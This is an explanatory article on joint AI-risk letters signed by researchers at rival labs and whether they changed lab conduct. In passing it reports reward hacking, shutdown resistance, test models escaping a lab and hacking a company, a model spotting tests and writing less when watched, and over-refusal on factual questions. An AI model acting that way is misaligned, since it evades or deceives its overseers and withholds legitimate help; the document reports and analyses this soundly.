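# Open letters and statements on AI risk signed by researchers from rival labs

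## What are these letters, and how could a signature matter?

Since 2015, employees of competing artificial intelligence (AI) companies have repeatedly signed joint public statements about the risks of the technology they build. One statement is a single sentence, another lists 23 principles, and the most recent is a short request to the United States government. These are cross-company signatures, meaning that employees of rival firms sign the same text as individuals and do not commit their employers to it unless a company endorses the text itself.

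Companies also sign letters. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 firms, including Nvidia and Amazon, that signed a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. A company's signature shows what position it is lobbying for, while its employees' signatures show what some people inside the company think, which may differ from what its press office would publish.

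The most important firms here are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Meta, which owns Facebook. They sell similar products to the same customers, recruit from the same small pool of researchers, and need enormous sums from investors to pay for computing power. None of them stays far ahead for long. *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi's newsletter, listed recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It put OpenAI's best model level with Anthropic's on one broad index of ability and three points behind on another. Anthropic's shares were due to go on public sale for the first time that day.

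Several labs also publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such protocols, according to Longterm Wiki's *16 companies committed to publish frontier AI safety protocols*. A framework covers the conduct of the company that wrote it and cannot restrain a less careful rival.

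That gap is why competition comes up in almost every discussion of the letters. A lab that holds back a model for more testing takes all the losses from the delay, while a competitor that carries on picks up the customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its headline from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. According to Axios, the leaders of the field were coming to agree that a slowdown might be necessary and that no single lab could risk going first.

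A text signed by people from several rival labs is unusual. Fortune (2026), reporting on the July 2026 statement, remarked that its signers came from companies "normally locked in fierce competition". They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI lab. When one lab warns of danger, readers may suspect that it is attacking a competitor or advertising the power of its own products. Agreement among rivals makes the first suspicion hard to sustain, but it does less to counter the second, because a whole industry can profit from a reputation for building powerful things.

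### The five main texts

The practice began with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Thousands of people signed its *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), including the founders of DeepMind and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference in Asilomar, California. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose founders took part, described them as "developed and agreed by AI leaders and scholars".

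The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) is a single sentence that compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a possible cause of human extinction. About two months earlier, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by a different non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, called for all labs to stop training their largest systems for at least six months. The pause letter is not among the five because the chiefs of the leading labs did not sign it.

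The two remaining texts came from inside the companies. Thirteen current and former employees, nearly all from OpenAI, wrote *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, and six withheld their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signers soon after publication and, by Willison's count, 1,324 a few days later. "Pacing" here means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development across all developers. Two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

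| Text | Date | Organiser | Request | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI systems robust and beneficial | AI researchers |
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Develop AI according to 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term risk | Mainly researchers and developers |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Nobody in particular |
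| Right-to-warn letter | June 2024 | Current and former lab employees | Four commitments to protect staff who raise concerns about risk | AI companies |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | Lab employees, with outside help | Support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government |

The same people often sign more than one letter, sometimes under a new employer. Ilya Sutskever signed in 2015 as a researcher at Google, in 2023 as chief scientist of OpenAI, and in 2026 from Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as a Berkeley professor and the 2026 statement as a vice president at Meta. The letters are therefore weaker evidence of spreading concern than the signature totals suggest, because some of the signatures come from one circle of researchers who have held a view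 for years and moved between companies.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and common knowledge

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that costs nothing to make and binds no one, whether or not it is true. When someone selling a used car says that it runs beautifully, the buyer learns almost nothing, because the seller would say so even if the gearbox were failing. A passer-by who tells a stranger which platform the train leaves from is also engaged in cheap talk, but the stranger has good reason to believe it because the passer-by gains nothing from lying. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two views they find among economists: that communication generally leads people to efficient outcomes, and that cheap talk is never credible. Its credibility depends largely on how far the speaker's interests overlap with the listener's.

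A costly signal is an act that gives others reason to believe someone because it would be too damaging for a person who did not mean it. For example, a car seller can offer to pay for all repairs over the next two years. He would lose money on the offer if the gearbox were about to fail, so it gives a buyer reason to believe the car is sound.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a slightly different definition. It counts a statement or action as costly if backing down would harm the sender politically, financially or in reputation. It describes four kinds of costly signal. Sunk costs come at the outset, as when a developer builds an expensive testing facility. Installment costs come later, for example through continuing verification. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. The fourth kind, tying hands, is a public commitment made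 before an audience that will remember it.

A signature most resembles the kind of signal called tying hands. Adding a name to a web page takes a minute and requires almost no sacrifice at the time. The signer faces a penalty only if they later do the opposite and somebody notices. If the text is so vague that no conduct could contradict it, signing it doesn't tie the signer's hands.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the heating fails in a block of flats and every tenant knows it. Each would withhold the rent, but only if the neighbours did the same. As long as they grumble in private, each has to guess about the rest, and they all go on paying. Then the tenants meet in the stairwell, someone asks who is cold, and every hand goes up. It is now common knowledge that they are all cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia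 of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the philosopher David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of the idea, in 1969. *Common Knowledge*, a post on the blog Melting Asphalt, uses the phrase "closeted knowledge" for the situation before the meeting.

Wording matters too. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* that blunt statements, unlike euphemisms, generate common knowledge. A list of signatures can therefore make it common knowledge that the signers agree, but only with what the letter says.

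### Four ways a signature could change conduct

A signature could plausibly change what a lab or a government does in four ways. The signer may keep a promise made in the letter. Outsiders may learn what insiders believe. Staff at rival labs may learn that others agree with them. Signers may also put pressure on an employer or a government.

Promise-keeping is the most direct of these, and it needs both a promise and a signer with the power to keep it. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a signatory of the Asilomar Principles. One of the principles is that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", which someone in his position can do or fail to do. Many signatures lack either the promise or the power. A junior engineer who signs has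 no say over when a model ships, and the extinction statement names a priority without asking anyone to take a particular step, so it would be hard to tell whether a signer had broken it.

The second possibility is that signatures carry information. The right-to-warn letter argued that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems and cannot all be relied on to share it. If so, the opinions of people who have seen that information are worth knowing, even when they can't disclose the basis for them. Zvi read the 2026 statement this way in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He wrote that, whatever one thinks of the request, the signatures show that many lab employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow.

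But the terror is Zvi's inference. He points out in the same post that the drafters chose words people could accept without endorsing any particular view of the risks or believing that the time to slow down had come, which is part of how they got so many names. A signature therefore shows agreement with a modest request, but not how afraid the signer is. The list includes only people who chose to sign, so a reader cannot tell how many colleagues declined or never saw the text.

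The Center for AI Safety says it meant its 2023 statement to "create common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another lab, Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing in 2026. Staff at one lab who privately favour more caution may assume that staff at other labs would exploit that caution. If they are wrong, they can learn so from a joint list of signatures. How much this helps depends on the kind of problem they face. The tenants only needed to know that the others would act. But if the labs are in a true prisoner's dilemma, each still gains by racing after it learns that its rivals would also like to slow down, so they need something more than a list to hold them to a slowdown.

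Signers can exert pressure through what they might do next or the attention they attract. An employer may worry about losing researchers who are hard to replace, and officials may find it easier to regulate an industry whose own staff ask for it. The right-to-warn signers sought to influence the companies, and the 2026 signers sought to influence Washington. The 2026 signers' employers put up little resistance. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

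Critics doubt that pressure of this kind achieves much when the request lacks detail. After an October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that it didn't explain how a ban would work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details, a claim that can be checked against what happens afterwards.

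### How to tell whether a letter changed anything

A change in conduct counts as evidence that a letter had an effect if it matches what the letter requested, comes after the letter, and has no better explanation.

The first condition is too easy to meet when a text is vague. Almost any safety measure matches a call to make extinction risk a global priority, so a match there is worth little. The right-to-warn signers asked companies, among other things, not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, which is specific enough that whether a company complies is a yes-or-no question.

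The second condition is mostly a matter of dates, and it rules out more than one might expect. For instance, Hassabis was calling for an international standards body for new AI models around the time of the 2026 statement. His call fits what the signers wanted, but Gold's report on the day the statement came out already described it as recent, so the statement cannot have prompted it.

The third is the hardest because of the letters' timing. Suppose a car hits a child outside a school, parents petition for a pedestrian crossing, and the council builds one. The crossing matches the petition and comes after it, but the accident that prompted the petition may have been enough to make the council build the crossing anyway.

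Open letters on AI tend to appear when concern is already rising. The Center for AI Safety introduced its 2023 statement by saying that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were "increasingly discussing" the risks of AI. The 2026 statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company. On the day it was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already saying in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace AI development. The same things that persuaded more than a thousand employees to sign were presumably influencing their bosses too.

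It is also hard to tell whether the July request influenced later events. On 30 November 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. The proposal resembles the July request made four months earlier. But in between, the escape had set off a heated argument in Silicon Valley over whether to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts* described, and Altman had been talking about pacing since July.

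Some evidence can separate a letter's effect from the effect of surrounding events. One kind is a change that copies an unusual detail of the request, which nobody else was asking for. Another is a change at the companies a letter addressed but not at similar companies it left out. A decision-maker may also say that the letter was the reason, though possibly just to look responsive. Such evidence is rare, so a letter that did matter will sometimes fail the third condition. If a petition gets the crossing built in March instead of September, the accident still looks like a sufficient explanation, and the public record doesn't show that the parents' petition sped up construction by six months.

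## Did research follow the 2015 research-priorities letter?

Research did follow the letter, and signatories did some of it. It is harder to say whether the letter caused that research, because the letter came out of a private meeting whose guests went on to fund research, apply for the funding and write several of the papers.

The institute held the meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without permission. Hassabis spoke in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, spoke in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, was science or fiction. Google's general counsel joined a panel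 on the law.

Some of the company researchers who later signed the letter had helped plan the meeting. The organising committee included DeepMind's three founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), whose company Google had bought the year before. It also included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft. They already took the subject seriously enough to organise a conference about it, so their signatures don't show that the letter persuaded them.

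### What the signers agreed to

The letter is four paragraphs long, and most of it describes recent progress in AI and the money and benefits that may follow. The signers then call for "expanded research" to ensure that AI systems are "robust and beneficial", meaning that they do what people want them to do. The word "risk" doesn't appear, and the strongest term for danger is "pitfalls". The signers did not promise to do the research themselves, say who should pay for it or suggest that anyone slow down.

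By 11 January more than 70 people had signed, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's page now gives the publication date as 28 October 2015, probably because the institute moved older material to a new website that day. The institute put the same date on Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), a press release from 1 July.

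Besides DeepMind's founders, the early signers included Norvig and Ilya Sutskever of Google, and Geoffrey Hinton, who worked for both Google and the University of Toronto. They also included Horvitz of Microsoft, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Guruduth Banavar of IBM. These companies were the rivals of the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet.

The early signatures on the Future of Life Institute's letter are better evidence of opinion in the field than the total, because anyone could sign later. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures, including those of journalists and filmmakers, when *AI Magazine* reprinted it in its Winter 2015 issue, and it has since passed 11,000.

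Even those names are hard to interpret. GiveWell, a charity evaluator then helping to run a grant-making project called Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that its staff weren't sure how many signers saw themselves as supporting research on losing control of advanced AI. That was one of many topics in a longer document attached to the letter. GiveWell's staff were concerned if the signers did support this research, and also if they didn't, because the people best placed to examine the question had then apparently signed without engaging with it.

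A signer could also simply have read the document, agreed with most of it and seen no need to publish a disclaimer about the rest.

### The research agenda

The attached document is the Future of Life Institute's companion paper, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Dewey was a researcher at Oxford, and Tegmark, an MIT physicist, is the institute's president. Hassabis and Horvitz were among those who gave comments on it.

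"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins its short-term list with economics and law. The questions include which jobs machines would take over and when, who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work. The paper then lists four kinds of computer science research, and its long-term half applies the same four to systems far more capable than those of 2015.

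| Kind of research | Near-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a system meets its formal specification | Proving the same of a system that modifies itself |
| Validity | Checking that a system which meets its specification has no unwanted effects | Getting a system to learn human values that nobody can write down in full |
| Security | Stopping outsiders from manipulating a system | Containing a system that may itself cause harm |
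| Control | Letting people step in once a system is running | Building a system that doesn't resist shutdown or a change of task |

An example borrowed from Russell's textbook shows the difference between verification and validity. A robot vacuum cleaner designed to pick up as much dirt as possible can do very well by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again and again. Verification would find no fault, because the robot meets its specification. The error is in the specification, which should have asked for a clean floor.

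The last entry in the table rests on a similar argument. A system that chooses whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it can't complete the task once it is off. The authors called for work on "corrigible" systems, which lack this tendency.

Russell and his co-authors argued that few researchers could confidently call the chance of such systems negligible, and that a non-negligible chance justified a modest investment, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They didn't claim that such systems were coming soon, but pointed out that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before another physicist thought of the chain reaction.

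The agenda was so broad that it is easy to find research that matches it. Both a study of truck drivers' wages and a theorem in formal logic would count. Much of the agenda was also older than the letter. In 2008–09 the main American association of AI researchers ran a panel on the long-term future of AI, co-chaired by Horvitz, and the panel recommended research into keeping complex systems from behaving unexpectedly.

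### Musk's $10 million

The first large sum came within days, when Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million on 15 January for a worldwide research programme (Siegel 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said, adding that he was committing the money because he agreed with them. Kumar, writing for the institute, also said that the researchers' widespread agreement had moved Musk to give.

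Musk gave the letter's message as his reason for donating, but the dates complicate his account. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, the announcement of Musk's donation was the climax of the Puerto Rico conference. If so, Musk had decided by 5 January, before the letter was public. He could still have seen the researchers agree in person, and the letter circulated at the conference, according to a researcher's entry on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015).

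Musk also needed little persuading. He signed the letter, and CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers when it welcomed his gift. The meeting, including the agreement expressed in the letter, most likely prompted a man who was already worried to fund something specific. The published signatures probably had little to do with his decision.

The companion paper did influence how the institute spent the money. According to GiveWell's summary, the institute's call for proposals used the paper's headings of verification, validity, security and control, with nearly the same explanations. However, the institute was behind both texts and would have needed some list of topics anyway.

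Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July the institute chose 37 to share about $7 million. Musk's contribution to the round was limited to $6 million, spread evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for later work. One grant of £1 million went jointly to CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Other winners worked on teaching machines human preferences, on getting AI systems to explain their decisions and on keeping weapons under human control.

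Many of the grant winners were already involved in the subject before the letter. Kumar and GiveWell together name ten researchers who received or led grants, and seven of them, including Russell, were early signers of the letter. The publicity may favour well-known names, so the share across all 37 projects could be lower.

Some of the research would probably have happened anyway. GiveWell thought it fairly likely that other funders would have supported some of the winners, but was far from sure they would have supported most. It also called the round the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, which is the strongest argument for an effect. An established professor could now apply for money to work on AI safety and point to a letter signed by leaders of the field to show that the subject was respectable.

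Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which today's frontier models depend, was under-represented among the round's projects, a gap that looks large in hindsight. GiveWell suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. Reviewers had advised finalists that bids under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out.

### Safety research inside the companies

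The companies' own work became visible in June 2016, when DeepMind announced a partnership with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch" for AI systems, according to eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*. It aimed to let people interrupt a learning system without the system learning to avoid interruption, a problem very close to the long-term control problem in the companion paper. The two researchers behind it, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, had both been in Puerto Rico and signed the letter.

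DeepMind's interest in AI safety predated the letter. In a 2011 interview, co-founder Shane Legg said AI worried him more than any other risk this century, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014. Given its founders' views, DeepMind would probably have started a safety team without the letter.

Two weeks after the DeepMind news, researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a joint agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from poor design, and listed five research problems. They explained them with a cleaning robot:

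- It may knock over a vase because its goal mentions only the dirt. The authors called this the problem of avoiding side effects.
- It may find a way to score well without doing the job, for example by covering its cameras so that it sees no mess. This is reward hacking.
- Its owner can't check every room, so it has to learn good behaviour from occasional feedback. This is scalable supervision.
- While trying out new ways to mop, it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. This is safe exploration.
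- What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, a problem the authors called distributional shift.

Reward hacking, as described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), is the validity problem from the 2015 paper, and the cleaning robot in the 2016 paper resembles the earlier paper's vacuum cleaner that dumped its dirt. This resemblance doesn't show that the 2016 paper descended from the letter, because the vacuum cleaner example came from a textbook published years earlier that both groups of researchers would have known. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also cites the letter among earlier calls for work on safety, which is better evidence of a connection.

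"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, two of whom, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting and signed the letter. Christiano then received one of the Future of Life Institute's grants. The lead author, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had helped Open Philanthropy review the first round of grant applications.

In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Chris Olah, another co-author of the paper, wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that researchers needed to ground their concerns in real machine learning. He and his co-authors wanted problems that people could start testing immediately on existing systems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called them "very practical". If the letter contributed to the paper, it did so partly by leaving a gap that machine-learning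 researchers wanted to fill.

Soon afterwards Amodei moved to OpenAI and led safety research there. In 2017 his team and DeepMind's published joint work, with Christiano as first author, on training systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Developers later used versions of this method to train chatbots. It is the most consequential research linked to the letter, through Christiano, who signed it and had held one of the first grants. But he was working on these questions before he signed, and OpenAI and DeepMind paid for the project themselves.

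The companies that did the research were those whose leading people had cared about it before the letter. LeCun's signature carried as much weight at Facebook as Hassabis's did at DeepMind, but Facebook built no comparable safety group at the time. LeCun later became one of the best-known sceptics of the idea that AI threatens human survival.

### The founding of OpenAI

Signers of the letter also helped increase competition among AI labs that year. On 11 December 2015, Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit AI lab, with $1 billion in pledges. Donors eventually gave only a fraction of that, but the pledges were more than a hundred times larger than the summer's grant round. Sutskever, another signer, left Google to lead the new lab's research.

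One motive was distrust of Google. On 25 May 2015, less than five months after the Puerto Rico meeting, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who had signed the letter alongside Google researchers and DeepMind's founders, backed the plan.

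None of this went against the letter. Its signers had agreed that research on safe AI was important, and OpenAI's founders said they wanted AI to benefit everyone. But the letter did not address who should build the technology, how fast, or how one developer could trust another. It made the signers' shared belief public, and two of the most prominent signers then acted as though that gave them no assurance about how Google would behave.

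Relations between Google and OpenAI stayed cool while their researchers worked together. MIRI, a Berkeley institute whose researchers had also signed the letter, noted in mid-2016 that Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company, had criticised the thinking behind OpenAI. Later that month he publicly supported AI safety research. Researchers at rival companies could write a paper together on reward hacking because doing so didn't lose either company customers.

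### Keeping models' reasoning readable

In July 2025 some 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. People or other software can read these steps and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. The researchers warned that changes in training could destroy this ability to monitor models. Their request was narrower than that of the 2015 letter. They asked developers, including some of their own employers, to measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

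Legg and Yoshua Bengio, both early signers of the 2015 letter, co-wrote the paper. Hinton, Sutskever and John Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, endorsed it.

OpenAI has done part of what they asked. In December 2025 it published tests of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, with results for its own models and several competitors'. Anthropic has broken the practice of keeping written reasoning out of scoring, by its own account through a mistake. In April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its automated scoring in about 8% of episodes in one stage of training, and that the error had also affected two earlier models. A model that is penalized for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave out incriminating steps.

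## Have the labs kept to the 2017 Asilomar Principles?

The labs have mostly kept to the principles where doing so didn't slow them down. They publish safety tests, and two of them have tested each other's models. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all say in their safety frameworks that they could lower their own safeguards if a rival is careless. They also use AI to speed up AI research, though the Asilomar signers wanted strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves.

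Compliance with the Asilomar Principles is easier to test than compliance with the 2015 letter, because the principles cover how developers should behave. The letter only called for more research, so a signer could hardly break it.

### How the conference chose the wording

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected views on how to manage AI from existing reports, merged those that overlapped and surveyed the invited guests about the result. They then revised the list heavily. At the meeting in January 2017, small groups discussed the new draft, added several principles and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the attendees how far they supported each version, and kept 23 principles, each backed by at least 90% of them.

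In his book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark names nearly 150 people who attended the Asilomar conference. They included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Google co-founder Larry Page and DeepMind's three founders. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, also attended.

The technology site Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious. The institute's account leaves out the rejected versions, but its interviews with signers show which wording bothered them. One principle warns against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it because he thought scientists shouldn't make strong assumptions about anything. But he disliked the hint that superhuman AI was coming soon, which he thought distracted from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer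 scientist at the University of Louisville, liked the principle because he thought safety researchers should plan for the most capable AI possible.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, objected to the wording of the principle on catastrophic risks, which calls for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said that if planners multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm, a very remote catastrophe can outweigh everything else.

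Requiring 90% agreement favours statements that people can accept for different reasons. Weld and Yampolskiy both signed, though they disagreed about how urgent superhuman AI was. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, told Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret the call for "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, so long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools. The principles are therefore a better record of wording the field could accept than of commitments to act.

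The list had nearly 2,300 signers when Gizmodo reported on it, and the Future of Life Institute now counts 5,720. Fewer than a third of them are AI or robotics researchers. Besides Hassabis, the signers included LeCun and Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's research director. Sam Altman's signature is harder to confirm, and he isn't among the attendees Tegmark names. None of these signatures bound a company, but Hassabis has run DeepMind ever since, so he can fairly be held responsible for more of its conduct than the others can for their employers'.

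### Racing and cutting corners

The race-avoidance principle asks developers to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Another principle opposes an "AI arms race", but it concerns only lethal autonomous weapons, as the Future of Life Institute (2017) explained.

People doubted from the start that companies could avoid a race. In the summer of 2017 Elon Musk, who had signed the principles, said that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would crush any that didn't. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) also quotes Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, who called cutting corners on safety "an act of selfishness". He argued that it only makes sense for a company that expects to keep most of the benefits of winning.

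The companies have since given a different reason for racing, that someone less careful would otherwise win. Their published policies apply that reasoning.

| Document | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | A careful rival comes close to building AGI first | OpenAI stops competing and helps the rival |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 version | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate |
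| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Google may not adopt some of its own |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, but must keep them stricter than the rival's |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 version | Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors | Anthropic may carry on where it had earlier promised to pause |

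OpenAI's Charter is the closest any lab has come to putting the race-avoidance principle into practice. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

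OpenAI has not stood aside for anyone. It can say that it hasn't broken its promise to do so, because it decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. A company's leaders are unlikely to decide to trust their strongest competitor with AGI, particularly if they left Google or fell out with former colleagues over who should be trusted with it.

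The Charter would have OpenAI do more for safety when a rival is careful, but the clauses in the later frameworks work in the opposite direction. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it do less when a rival is careless. OpenAI reasoned that once another company has released a dangerous system, the world is already exposed to the danger and OpenAI's own precautions prevent less of it. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has really changed, announce any adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cited the clause as evidence that no company wants to slow down first.

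Google DeepMind made a similar argument about protections that help only if everybody has them. For example, closely guarding a model against theft achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one from a competitor.

It makes sense for any one company to relax its safeguards when a rival does, because its own restraint then protects few people. But if each company promises to be strict only as long as the others are, a single lapse can end the protection at all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the careless rival limits the decline, but still lets its safeguards fall to somewhere above that rival's level.

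Anthropic's change in February 2026 went further because its earlier promise was stronger. Since 2023 its policy had committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it both led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also blamed the lack of government regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. In place of the old promise, Anthropic promised to publish its safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks.

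None of this plainly breaks the race-avoidance principle. The signers called for companies to cooperate, and a pause by one company isn't cooperation. Anthropic's leaders have also called for rules that would bind everyone. But until companies cooperate, one of the few things each can offer is a promise to keep to a standard whatever its competitors do, and Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise of this kind.

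The evidence that labs have actually cut corners is patchier than the evidence from their written policies. Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, after allowing six months for GPT-4. Her sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That could be true, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told her that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing.

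More recently, outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and the company released it anyway, according to Rodriguez. Astra identified its tests as tests about half the time, and it wrote much less when testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning. OpenAI had made a real sacrifice for safety before the release by pausing its largest training run for several weeks to improve security, but it didn't wait for the testers' question to be answered.

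### Cooperation, trust and transparency

The signers also wanted "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers. Conn (2017), in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, noted that this covers AI work in general as well as safety work, so it can mean anything from sharing test results to giving away trade secrets. Susan Craw, a computing professor, suspected it would suit universities better than companies. John Havens, who led an ethics programme at the engineers' association IEEE, wanted the next sentence to be "Give me a next step to make that happen."

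The labs have taken some steps on safety. Several joined the Partnership on AI, a body for sharing good practice, before the conference, so the principles can't have prompted that. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models refused fewer but got more wrong.

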